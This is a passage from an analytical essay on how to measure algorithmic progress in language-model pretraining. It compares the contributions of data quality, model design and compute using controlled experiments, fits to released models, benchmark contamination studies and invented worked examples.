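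Patel and Han also point out that most of their corpora are different selections from the same source, Common Crawl. Developers can keep improving their selections for a while, but this doesn't add to the finite stock of text. Patel and Han didn't test text from new sources, text that experts write for training, or synthetic data. If synthetic data can't extend the stock much, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall, though they say they have no particular reason to think this will happen.

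The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. A test of programming or difficult reasoning would favour different text and could give a very different multiplier for the same corpora. The makers of recent corpora often choose filters by how well the resulting models do on easy question-and-answer benchmarks, so a suite of such benchmarks would favour recent corpora over older ones whose makers had other goals.

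### Why loss is the wrong yardstick

Scores on ten benchmarks are noisy. Loss would give much smoother curves, which is why researchers normally use it to compare model designs. But when the training text changes too, the result depends on which text they use to measure the loss.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied this dependence with over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on one text against its loss on another. For models trained on the same corpus, the points fell close to a single curve:

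L_y = E_y + K(L_x − E_x)^κ

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two texts, and K and κ are fitted constants. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that any model trained on that corpus could reach on each text. They depend on the training corpus as well as the test text, as one might expect from the earlier algebra.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the training setup at a time. Changing the corpus moved the points onto a clearly different curve, and even removing duplicates from the Pile moved them slightly. Changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings made almost no difference, and neither did replacing a Transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network. A better design can move a model along its curve to a given loss with less compute, but the training text largely determines which curve the model is on.

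The table shows the losses of three models with 417 million parameters and the same design, each after about 8 billion tokens of training. The last column is the average loss on the correct answers to five benchmarks.

| Training text | Loss on the Pile | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Average loss on five corpora | Average loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
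| FineWeb-Edu | 3.89 | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 4.05 | 3.29 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The models trained on the Pile and on FineWeb-Edu each have by far the lowest loss on their own training corpus. A multiplier measured by loss on either corpus would therefore mostly reflect how closely the training data resembles the test text. Averaging over several corpora doesn't solve the problem, because the Pile model has the lowest average loss on text but a much higher loss on benchmark answers than the FineWeb-Edu model.

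The design matters much less than the corpus. After training on the Pile, a Mamba model of about the same size had an average loss on benchmark answers of 4.70, compared with 4.68 for the Transformer. The gap was larger after training on FineWeb-Edu, with 3.88 for Mamba and 4.04 for the Transformer, but still much smaller than the gap between the two corpora. These models are small, and an unusual design might behave differently. But the results suggest that loss on one text is a reasonable way to compare common designs, as long as every model trains on the same corpus.

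The Pile also did badly in Patel and Han's experiment, finishing behind the older and much smaller OpenWebText. Its makers combined 22 sources for variety, including medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. Patel and Han suspect that much of this text does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The exact value of the Pile's multiplier is unreliable because they extrapolated it. They expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales because it contains much more text.

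On these benchmarks, the field's data got worse between OpenWebText and the Pile. Loss on the Pile would almost certainly have shown an improvement, and a test of legal or medical knowledge might have too. Benchmark scores are better than loss for comparing corpora, but the result still depends on which benchmarks are used. The 12.0x figure measures the value of better text for answering a particular set of questions.

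### Progress in design on a single corpus

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* varies only the model design. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs on the same corpus, C4, so their losses are comparable. They wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Their own total of about 3,360x at 2023 compute levels is the product of three gains. Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer gives 352x, correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size gives 3.7x, and all the other design changes together give 2.6x. The first two gains, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

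This sum excludes data because the researchers ran no experiments on it. The published comparisons they cite put most older web corpora within a factor of 3 of each other in compute efficiency, although DCLM-Baseline's creators claimed 10x for theirs. In a separate total for small models, Gundlach and colleagues allow 3x for better datasets. They also cite Patel and Han's experiment as a sign that newer corpora such as UltraFineWeb could matter more.

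The gain that design changes leave unexplained is not a reliable measure of data's contribution. The gap between 3,360x and 22,000x is a factor of 6.5, and Gundlach and colleagues list data selection as one possible cause, along with better tokenisers, many small innovations and errors in their fitted exponents. The exponent errors alone could account for the gap, since it ranges from a factor of 45 to nothing across the totals in their sensitivity test. Ho and colleagues' estimate is also based on how well models predict text, so it could miss much of the improvement that better data brings to benchmark scores.

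The two experiments cover different changes, so their results can differ on whether design or data mattered more without conflicting. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs. They also chose the best model size for every combination of recipe and corpus, which leaves out the correction to Kaplan and colleagues' advice. Their 3.7x for models therefore excludes both of the changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' total. Neither study finds a very large gain from the smaller improvements that remain.

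The choice of baseline can determine whether efficiency appears to improve at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. They assume this design is a constant 2x more efficient than an ordinary Transformer. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs increases with compute. The same models show no growth in efficiency when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer.

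The constant 2x may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies of mixtures of experts, with estimated gains of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20 FLOP. Within each study, the gain grows with compute. Forethought also cites Mohri and colleagues as evidence that gains from filtering shrink with compute. If both trends continue, model design would account for a larger share of progress at the scale of leading labs than it did at 10^19 FLOP.

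A compute multiplier can also fail to capture the benefit of a design that makes larger training runs possible. Patel and Han argue that much research on models has had this aim, because older designs can become unstable, run out of memory or train too slowly as models grow. Their GPT-3 recipe had sudden jumps in its training signal on the Pile even at these small budgets. If an old design fails completely at 10^25 FLOP and extra compute would not fix it, no finite multiplier describes the advantage of a design that works. The same is true of a corpus that can reach a loss the old corpus can't reach with any amount of compute.

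## Estimates from released models and practitioners' accounts

Few controlled experiments go above 10^22 FLOP, which is far below the compute used to train leading models. To estimate progress at full scale, researchers have to use released models. They collect each model's release date, training compute and performance, estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute, and call the remainder progress. These records include no measure of the quality of the training text, so the remainder includes its contribution.

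### Lines on a graph

The simplest approach picks a level of performance and tracks how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Another fixes the compute and tracks how performance rises. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on the exam questions of MMLU. In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho calculates from this gap that methods improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses both approaches.

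These comparisons combine the gains from better text, better design and better tuning, and each line is based on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain in one month compounds to a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, per year.

The estimate also depends on the performance level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.7 months. The second figure is so short for the same reason that multipliers are huge near a loss floor. Early designs could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute, so almost any newer model that reaches it looks enormously more efficient.

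Fitting a scaling law avoids the need to choose a single level, because it in effect averages over many. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that this needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

### Images: mostly a compute gain

Erdil and Besiroglu's own law predicts an image classifier's accuracy as a product:

accuracy = s(effective compute) · s(effective data)

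The function s rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. Effective compute grows with physical compute, effective data grows with the number of training images, and both grow with the year of publication. Because the two factors multiply, a shortage of images limits accuracy however much compute the developer uses.

In the fitted law, each year of progress was worth about 2.7 times as much compute and 1.5 times as many images. The paper gives these as continuous growth rates of 101% and 38%. The 95% interval for the image multiplier runs from 0.6 to 3.8, so the fit doesn't establish that images became more useful.

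The credit due to data or design depends on which improves first, so Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have improved. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much later model, they assign 44% of the improvement to more compute, 15% to more images, 36% to methods that use compute better and 6% to methods that use images better.

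This is weak evidence that data quality mattered little, because the models offered few chances to detect its effect. AlexNet and two of the newer networks in the comparison were trained on image sets of the same size. The researchers also had so little information about data that some of their resampled fits gave unrealistic values. They therefore added a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, which shrinks a poorly measured effect more than a well-measured one.

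### Text: a total without a reliable split

Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, judged by their loss on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. By their central estimates, each parameter became 1.06 times as effective every year and each token of data 2.5 times as effective. These gains multiply to 2.6x a year, and data efficiency accounts for 94% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

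But the intervals for both yearly gains include zero. When the researchers resampled their models and refitted the law, a larger gain for parameters came with a smaller one for data. The total gain was positive in about 95% of the resamples. In his later review, Ho calls the larger estimate for data "pretty weak evidence", because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters.

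Released models give a better estimate of the total gain than of its split between the model and data terms of the loss, because developers increased model size and training text together. Suppose the loss is 3.0, with 1.5 from each term (Ho and colleagues' main fit has no floor). A year later, a model with the same number of parameters and training tokens has a loss of 2.94. The drop could come from a 4% fall in either term or a 2% fall in both.

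| What improved | Yearly gain with the fitted exponents | Data's share |
|---|---|---|
| Model term only | 1.8x | None |
| Both terms equally | 2.2x | 63% |
| Data term only | 2.8x | All |

The predicted loss for this model is the same in all three cases, but the share of the gain attributed to data ranges from none to all, while the total changes by only half. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need models from different years, some very large for the amount of text they were trained on and others very small. Developers have little reason to train such models.

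The split between parameters and data changed greatly in one of the paper's own variants, in which Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the advantage of the Transformer. The central estimates then implied that each year parameters lost about a third of their value while tokens became almost seven times as valuable. The implied total also rose, from 2.6x to 4.3x a year, but by less than the data component.

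Even a precise split of the gains between parameters and data would not isolate data quality. A token can become more useful because the text is better or because the network learns more from the same text, and Ho and colleagues say their model can't distinguish the two. Better text could also show up as a gain for parameters, since filtering the data changed every constant of the scaling law in experiments by Ardalani and colleagues.

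### The range of estimates

Later estimates use benchmark scores and more recent models, and most are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fits lines through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and estimates gains of 16x to 60x a year. The table gives the figures for training that Ho lists in the review, which also includes an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

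| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Mainly a fitted law | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Fitted law | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparison of models | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| MIRI | Lines on a graph | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Fitted law | 3x | 2x to 40x |

Ho's own guess, which covers both pretraining and post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He says it might change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x a year. It lists data as an input separate from algorithms, but efficiency figures inferred from released models already include gains from better data, so a forecaster who added those gains to such a figure would count them twice.

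A rate of 10x a year implies a millionfold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Ho doubts that differences in design could account for it. Patel and Han measured a gain of about 15x over six years from new recipes and new corpora together. Their experiment used small models and public text, with no post-training, so it leaves out much of what a released model benefits from. But the size of the gap also suggests that the estimates from released models include more than a general improvement in efficiency.

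Ho suggests that the fast rates could come from better data or from design changes whose benefit grows with compute. He thinks data better explains the past year, when capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. He isn't convinced that better data fully accounts for the rates, though, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

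### Laboratories are not equally good

Every fitted law in the table whose method is clear treats progress as a function of the date. Ho and colleagues' law, for example, gives every developer the same efficiency in a given year. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers differ in efficiency, and that a developer's efficiency affects how much compute and data it chooses to use.

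If the labs with the best methods need less data to release a leading model, and therefore use less, models trained on small datasets will do nearly as well as those trained on large ones, and the fit will underestimate how much the amount of data matters. Because datasets have also grown over time, the fit will then attribute some of the gains from that growth to the time trend, making the estimated rate of progress too high. If the best labs also have the largest datasets, the bias goes the other way.

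Whitfill tested this on simulated data, using the real dataset sizes and years from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when the correlation between a lab's efficiency and its dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed labs differ.

He also has a hint about the real direction. In controlled experiments the data exponent β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. The growth rate of data efficiency is the yearly gain divided by β, so the larger exponent would cut that rate about ninefold. A token would then become worth about 1.1 times as much each year instead of 2.5 times.

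Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the exponents could differ for other reasons. If the true law has a floor, fitting it without one makes the dependence on data look weaker, but it also shrinks the yearly gain in about the same proportion, so the ratio of the two would stay about the same. Ho and colleagues doubt that a missing floor explains the difference, because adding one hardly changed their exponents. They suspect instead that their models cover too narrow a range of compute to give precise estimates of the exponents.

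Filtering is another reason to expect overstated progress. Labs that differ only in how strictly they filter would show the negative correlation that inflates the estimate. But rich labs can afford both better text and more of it, and nobody outside the labs knows which effect is larger. Whitfill suggests using experiments, or cases in which an outside event changed a lab's compute but not its methods.

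### The view from inside the field

People who train models know about changes that aren't visible in released models. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about 4x a year in compute, according to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. His examples were changes to the network's design and more efficient use of hardware. The post argues that, apart from the Transformer itself, better learning algorithms have contributed less than 10x since 2018. It suggests that some of Amodei's compute multipliers may really be gains from data, but acknowledges that his description doesn't sound that way.

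Millidge argued in August 2025 that most "algorithmic" progress is data progress. He compares Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, with Meta's older Llama 2, and considers their designs and training methods practically identical. He thinks Llama 2's approach would need orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3's performance, even with unlimited text of the kind Llama 2 was trained on. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's datasets, which are larger and much closer to the tasks that developers test models on.

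Millidge says that his argument rests on experience and that he presents no detailed evidence. The comparison mixes several causes, since Qwen3 was trained on more and better text, and released models also differ in tuning and post-training. He proposed a crossed experiment like the one Patel and Han later ran. That experiment found a larger gain from data than from recipes, which supports the direction of his claim but not "almost all".

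On the forum LessWrong, some readers cited Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* against him, because it explains most of the measured progress without improvements in data. The paper leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, and the version one commenter quoted left only 3.18. But both the paper and the estimate it is meant to explain rely on loss, which can miss much of the benefit of better data. One of the paper's researchers replied that they had never claimed data must fill the gap, and that their measure doesn't capture improvement in capabilities more broadly.

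Another commenter defended the role of design by noting that the paper had tested only six innovations, while by his count the field had produced more than 40. His untested examples include an optimiser called Muon, which he estimated gives a gain of about 2x on its own. But many of the innovations on his list date from after mid-2023, where the paper's coverage ends. Gains in design also often overlap, so a long list doesn't establish a large total.

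### Gopher and the missing books

The same commenter gave an example of a tenfold gain that he said involved no distillation, synthetic data or text aimed at benchmarks. He compared three families of models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes: DeepMind's Gopher from 2021, and Cerebras-GPT and Pythia from 2023. Gopher matched the other two's scores on HellaSwag, the test of sensible continuations, with about a tenth of the compute, even though it followed the older advice on model size, which wastes compute.

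The commenter found no technique in Gopher's paper that obviously explained the gap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the training text might. Gopher's corpus included a large collection of news and 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the Pile, which the other two families trained on. Unpublished techniques or better tuning could also explain the gap, and the post treats the comparison as weak evidence either way, perhaps leaning towards data.

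Models trained on the Pile also did badly on benchmarks in Patel and Han's experiment, which somewhat strengthens the case for data as the explanation. A tenfold gap on HellaSwag could therefore be due more to the Pile than to DeepMind's methods.

The dates also support Whitfill's objection. A line from Gopher to the two later families would show efficiency falling tenfold in two years. This apparent fall reflects differences between developers in their training text, their methods or both. A law that assigns one level of efficiency to each year has to treat those differences as noise.

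### What spending can show

Developers' spending on data is another argument for its importance. According to Ho's review, Surge AI, which sells labelled data, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each have billions in data-related costs, including reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and is scored. Millidge describes experts with doctorates writing questions and worked answers, and environments that copy well-known websites in detail.

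The spending is good evidence that developers expect better data to improve their products, but it can't be converted into a multiplier. A developer with a compute budget of tens of billions would sensibly pay a billion for data that made the compute even 10% more useful. Much of the purchased data also goes into post-training, where Ho finds too little public information on compute to estimate a trend. Forecasters therefore can't use the spending to estimate how much of a pretraining gain came from text.

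### Data aimed at the test

Millidge compares today's models to a child whose parents have prepared it from birth for one exam. He expects Llama 2 to know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. If he is right, a multiplier based on benchmarks measures progress on the tasks that developers prepared for and overstates progress on other tasks.

Even a few examples of a task in the training data can raise a model's score on it. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the fine-tuning data of two models built on LLaMA for examples of tasks used to test them. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of one task, judging whether a sentence follows from another, and Vicuna improved on LLaMA by 10.6% on that task. Alpaca's data contained none, and it improved by 3.1%. The rest of the two models' fine-tuning data also differs, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.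 *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) cites two studies in which OpenAI's models did significantly better on benchmarks that predated the model than on newer ones, after adjusting for difficulty.

Converting scores into compute magnifies any advantage from familiarity with the test. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a new model beats an old one by 20 points with the same compute. Its multiplier is 100. If 5 of the 20 points come from familiarity with the test, the multiplier for the underlying skill is only about 32, so the original figure is about three times too high.

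This may help explain why benchmark-based estimates tend to exceed Ho and colleagues' 3x, which comes from loss on ordinary text. The estimates also cover different years and include different amounts of post-training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of targeted data. Ho thinks the problem should make forecasters only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise somewhat beyond what developers test. He says he doesn't know how to make that more precise.

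Targeted data can produce real gains. If a developer buys thousands of programming exercises and its model becomes better at programming for customers, a programming benchmark is a fair way to measure the improvement. Applying the multiplier from that benchmark to legal research or to AI capabilities in general would be a mistake. Apple's data selection, for instance, helped far more on some benchmarks than on others.

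Preparing every model for the test before comparing them can reduce the distortion. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning on the test questions, without using the correct answers. To check for overfitting, the researchers trained models on half the questions and tested them on the other half. They also cite a finding that further reinforcement learning with checkable answers helps base models a lot on mathematics but adds little to models already fine-tuned for it. Some of the gap between an old model and a new one may therefore disappear after a little training on the test task. In that case, a multiplier measured before that training would overstate the progress made in the years between the two models.

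## The arguments for one index and for a separate data axis

Estimates from released models combine all kinds of improvement into one number. Researchers can report a gain from data in at least four ways, and an invented example makes them easier to compare.

Suppose a lab has crawled 1 trillion tokens of web text. A new filter keeps 250 billion of them, and each kept token is worth three average tokens from the crawl. The lab always trains a model with 5 billion parameters, so its runs differ only in how much text they process. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume a token keeps its full value for four passes and adds nothing after that.

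| Tokens processed | Training compute | Worth without the filter, in fresh crawl tokens | Worth with the filter | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 100 billion | 300 billion | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 3 |
| 2 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 trillion | 3 trillion | 1.5 |
| 4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 trillion | 3 trillion | 0.75 |

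The multiplier stays at 3 until the lab has read the filtered text four times, and then falls.

### One number

The simplest way to report the filter's gain is as a single number, "3x", which is easy to compare with the gains from other improvements. The number also translates directly into money. In Amodei's example, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2x multiplier cuts the cost of a given coding score from $10 million to $5 million. A manager can use such figures to choose between a new filter and a new network design. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) uses the same unit to compare its way of choosing text with other methods.

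Forecasters often don't need to know where a gain came from either. To estimate how soon a smaller lab could afford to match today's best model, they need the total fall in required compute. Ho's review for Epoch AI cites an argument that a prominent forecast of artificial general intelligence, with a median of around 2050, may have been over a decade too late because it underestimated that total.

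But a reader who sees only "3x" will expect a filtered run on 4 trillion tokens to match a run on 12 trillion fresh tokens from the crawl. It will match a run on only 3 trillion. The forecast is four times the actual result, and the lab would have done better without the filter.

Defenders of the single number can reply that every index has this weakness. A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods, but people gradually buy different goods, so comparisons across fifty years mean little. Statisticians update the basket and link short comparisons together, and the index stays useful from one year to the next. A compute multiplier can work the same way. A lab that measured 3x at both 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens could sensibly use that figure to plan a run of 500 billion. But long-range forecasts apply the figure far outside the range where it was measured.

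*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a separate problem, double counting. Suppose a lab buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40% before its engineers restore it to 60%. Treating the recovery as a 1.5x multiplier while also counting all the new chips as extra compute would count the same gain twice. Stronger weight decay can lead to the same mistake when training text is scarce, if it only recovers part of the benefit of extra compute that was lost to repeating the text.

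### A number with its conditions

The lab could instead report a multiplier of 3 for a 5-billion-parameter model at 3 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^22 FLOP, with a crawl of 1 trillion tokens and a named test. It should name the test because any way of selecting text favours some tasks over others, often unintentionally, as *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* points out. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph*, the average multiplier over other methods ranged from 1.27 to 2.42, but the multiplier over random selection reached 3.7 on a test of choosing the right ending to a story.

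The report should also give the direction of the comparison, which *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* says people often overlook. In the example, the size of the gain at 2 trillion tokens depends on the direction. An unfiltered run needs 1.5 times the compute to match the filtered run, but a filtered run needs only a third of the compute to match the unfiltered one.

In their tests of pre-pretraining, Stern and colleagues compared methods at equal compute in three settings: with scarce text, with plentiful text, and with models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. In the first two, they searched for the best model size for each method and budget, since better data may change the best size.

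Even a careful report can mislead, because a reader who sees a multiplier of 3 at two scales a factor of ten apart might reasonably conclude that the multiplier doesn't depend on scale. The most direct check is to try several strengths of filter at the full compute budget and keep the best, an approach that *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* calls straightforward. A leading lab can rarely afford that for its largest run. But the report could also state that the filtered corpus holds 250 billion tokens. A reader who knows roughly how many passes are useful could then work out, without more training runs, that the filter will start to lose value at about 1 trillion processed tokens.

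### Three terms

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge argues for reporting compute, algorithms and data separately, partly because people can mistake gains from data for gains from compute. He expects a model of GPT-4's size would do much worse if trained on GPT-3's kind of data, but probably nobody has trained one, so people credit scale with the whole improvement. Separate terms would also let a forecaster ask what happens if one of the three stops growing.

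However, it is unclear what belongs under "data". Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the gains in language models to increased compute and training data, and 5% to 40% to new algorithms. In that split, the amount of text goes with compute and its quality goes with algorithms. Because the number of tokens is already part of C = 6ND, a report with separate terms for compute, data and algorithms would have to separate out the quality of the text without counting the amount twice.

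The terms also may not multiply to the total gain. Suppose last year's run processed 1 trillion unfiltered tokens, this year's processed 2 trillion filtered ones, and nothing else changed. If the lab measures each change on its own, it reports 2x for compute, 1x for algorithms and 3x for data. A reader would infer a total of 6x, but this year's run is worth 3 trillion fresh tokens, so the true total is 3x. If the lab instead credits the changes in sequence, compute gets 2x and the filter gets 1.5x when compute is counted first, but the filter gets all 3x and the extra compute gets nothing when the filter is counted first.

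Averaging the two orders gives about 1.4x for compute and 2.1x for data, which multiply to 3. This is a reasonable way to divide credit for past gains, but it fails as a forecast. A reader would expect another doubling of compute to bring another 1.4x, when on the filtered corpus it would bring nothing. Reporting both orders would avoid this mistake and show that the lab had used up its text.

### A frontier of compute and text

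The fourth kind of report lists the combinations of compute and unique text that reach the same result. To match a run on 3 trillion fresh tokens, the lab needs 9 × 10^22 FLOP and 750 billion crawled tokens without the filter, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP and 1 trillion crawled tokens with it. The filter saves two thirds of the compute but uses a third more crawled tokens. Whether the filter is worth using depends on whether the lab is short of compute or of crawled text.

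Qin and colleagues mapped such a frontier for a model with 30 million parameters. When both text and compute were scarce, extra passes over the same text lowered the loss fastest. Further along the frontier, it was best to increase compute and text in equal proportion, and eventually fresh text mattered most. They found this path by following the steepest fall in loss, without accounting for price. A lab that has to pay people to write its text should take a different path from one that can crawl more of the web.

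Where compute is plentiful, a data multiplier may be enough. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) calculates one from a reference method's curve of loss against data, as in the fixed-corpus experiments. But it reports only ratios between two methods, so that the choice of reference matters less.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* gives a reason to hope that these gains will persist as the corpus grows. Two methods that would both learn to predict text perfectly, apart from its inherent randomness, must have the same loss floor. If their exponents also match, the data multiplier is the same for a corpus of any size. Stern and colleagues describe a benchmark called slowrun that tests the data axis alone by fixing a sample of 100 million tokens from FineWeb and leaving compute almost unlimited.

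A reader could also misunderstand the data multiplier. The filter's multiplier is 3 when counted in kept tokens, because the 250 billion tokens it keeps are worth 750 billion from the crawl. The reader might think the lab had tripled its supply of text, when it had thrown away a quarter of the supply's value, which makes the multiplier 0.75 when counted in crawled tokens.

*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives both a compute multiplier and a data multiplier for a change in network design. The network adds its final internal state for each token to the input for the next. With a budget of two epochs for an ordinary Transformer of the same size, the new design needed 8% more compute than the Transformer at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, but 44% to 48% less at 400. A single multiplier would not show this reversal. In a separate comparison,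 with three epochs on 100 unique tokens per parameter, the new design matched the Transformer's loss with 41% less unique text.

However, both multipliers assume a fixed model size. According to Huang and colleagues' fitted law, an ordinary Transformer 20% to 27% larger would reach a lower loss with the same compute and the same text. The new design's advantage is a smaller finished model that is cheaper to run, so its compute multiplier doesn't measure a general saving in training.

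Measuring a full frontier takes many training runs, and it doesn't give forecasters a single trend to extend. But a report could give just its two ends: the compute multiplier when text is plentiful and the data multiplier when compute is plentiful. For the invented filter, these are 3 and 0.75 (in crawled tokens), so a reader can tell that the filter will become less useful as text becomes scarce.

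### Do gains from data compound?

Forecasters who multiply yearly gains together assume that old gains keep their value. A commenter on the forum LessWrong questions this by imagining a farm whose apple harvest grows tenfold in one year, its orange harvest in the next and its pear harvest in the third. If the farm started with equal amounts of each, its total harvest has grown tenfold, not a thousandfold. The commenter thinks most algorithmic progress is like this, useful for the models of its time and irrelevant a few years later. Better pretraining data is one of the main examples, because it stops helping larger models that need more text.

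Another commenter replied that most improvements still beat what they replaced, giving examples such as the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. They also cited published measurements as evidence that gains can compound over at least three years. The examples they named are all changes to design or training methods, so those examples don't bear on the point about data.

Experiments by Mohri and colleagues support the claim that gains from filtering fade, but suggest that this could take years. Extrapolating from small runs, the researchers predict that an unfiltered crawl of 240 trillion tokens could overtake RefinedWeb, a filtered version, at about 10^30 FLOP. Forethought puts today's largest runs between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, leading labs would reach 10^30 FLOP in four to six years.

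Larger models also make better use of bad text. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words in random order to a small corpus. This hurt a model with 15 million parameters, but in most cases it improved a model with 330 million once training was long enough. They suggest that a large model can learn that France and Paris are connected even from a scrambled page about them.

The gain from a filter can't fade below zero, because a lab can loosen or drop a filter that no longer helps. In the invented example, the lab would train on the whole crawl for a run of 4 trillion tokens and gain nothing from the filter. Gains from a bigger corpus grow with scale, since extra text doesn't help a run too small to use it but helps a data-bound run a great deal. Combining both under "data progress" in a forecast leaves it unclear whether the total will rise or fall with scale.

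### Using up a finite stock

Curation can only select from existing text, so if the values of individual tokens are additive, the multiplier of a filter that keeps a fraction f of a crawl can't exceed 1/f. A single pass over 15 trillion tokens uses a sixteenth of the 240 trillion that Mohri and colleagues consider, so even perfect selection could make that text at most 16 times as valuable as the same amount of average text from the crawl.

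This limit falls as runs grow. If the number of tokens per run more than doubles each year, as the Chinchilla ratio implies at current growth in compute, the limit reaches 2 in under three years, or in a little over four years if labs can train on every token four times without loss of value. Real text contains many near-copies, so token values don't add up exactly and the dates are rough. But the gains that curation brought to small runs can't continue at the same rate in runs that need half the crawl.

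Synthetic data gets around the limit only if it adds something the stock lacks. Paraphrases seem to add little for large models, judging by the falling ceiling that Qin and colleagues fitted.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions a more promising source, training a model on answers that took an AI system a long time to work out. If a program can check those answers, the resulting text may contain correct solutions that no existing page has. A lab can keep producing such text as long as it has problems and compute, but an index has to count the compute used.

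Labs can also pay people to write new text. Millidge thinks the need for so much expert-written material is a slight reason to expect artificial general intelligence later, because today's models seem to need examples of every skill. He thinks algorithmic progress may take over as the easy gains from data run out.

### Automated research on data

Forecasts of what happens when AI systems take over AI research depend heavily on how long data gains last. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that many past improvements to pretraining corpora look like ones automated researchers could find by changing the text, training a model on it and seeing whether the model improves.

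Most automated research projects have worked on code rather than training data, according to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. It set an AI agent to work on training data for models that handle both images and text. Five researchers had spent months building the original data pool and tuning its mixture, and the pool took more than 200,000 hours on H100 chips to develop. At a typical 4 × 10^14 operations per second, that is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.3% of a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A leading lab could run many such searches.

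Small experiments may favor the wrong changes. An agent that tested the invented filter in runs of up to 1 trillion tokens would report a dependable 3x gain. Ho's review quotes a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

Mohri and colleagues shrank the crawl along with the training run, so that a shortage of text would appear in small experiments too. But model size still affected the results. With 15 million parameters, unfiltered text looked unlikely ever to beat four of their five filtered versions, but with 330 million it beat all five. An automated researcher that used only the smallest models would have chosen filtered text, which was the worse choice for the larger model.

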